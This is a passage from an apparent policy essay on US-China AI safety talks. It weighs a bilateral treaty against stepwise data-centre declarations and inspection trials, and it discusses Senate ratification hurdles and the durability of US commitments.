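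Their objection is serious, but it is a better reason to let others join early than to wait until everyone agrees. Chan told AFP, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that even an arms control treaty between the two powers is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A treaty among all states would need the consent of both powers and everyone else. The two would more plausibly begin by declaring their largest data centres and letting outside experts test inspection methods on a few of them, before negotiating any ceiling. In most cases this would need no new law, and it would reveal little that satellites do not already show.

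A binding ceiling would also need support beyond the president's. The US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds majority, and a new president can abandon an informal understanding between leaders, as Trump's team dropped Biden's dialogue in 2025. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so Trump would need votes from a party that has called for stricter domestic rules but has little reason to give him a diplomatic success. China's leaders face no such vote, but they have to judge whether a US commitment will last beyond the next election.
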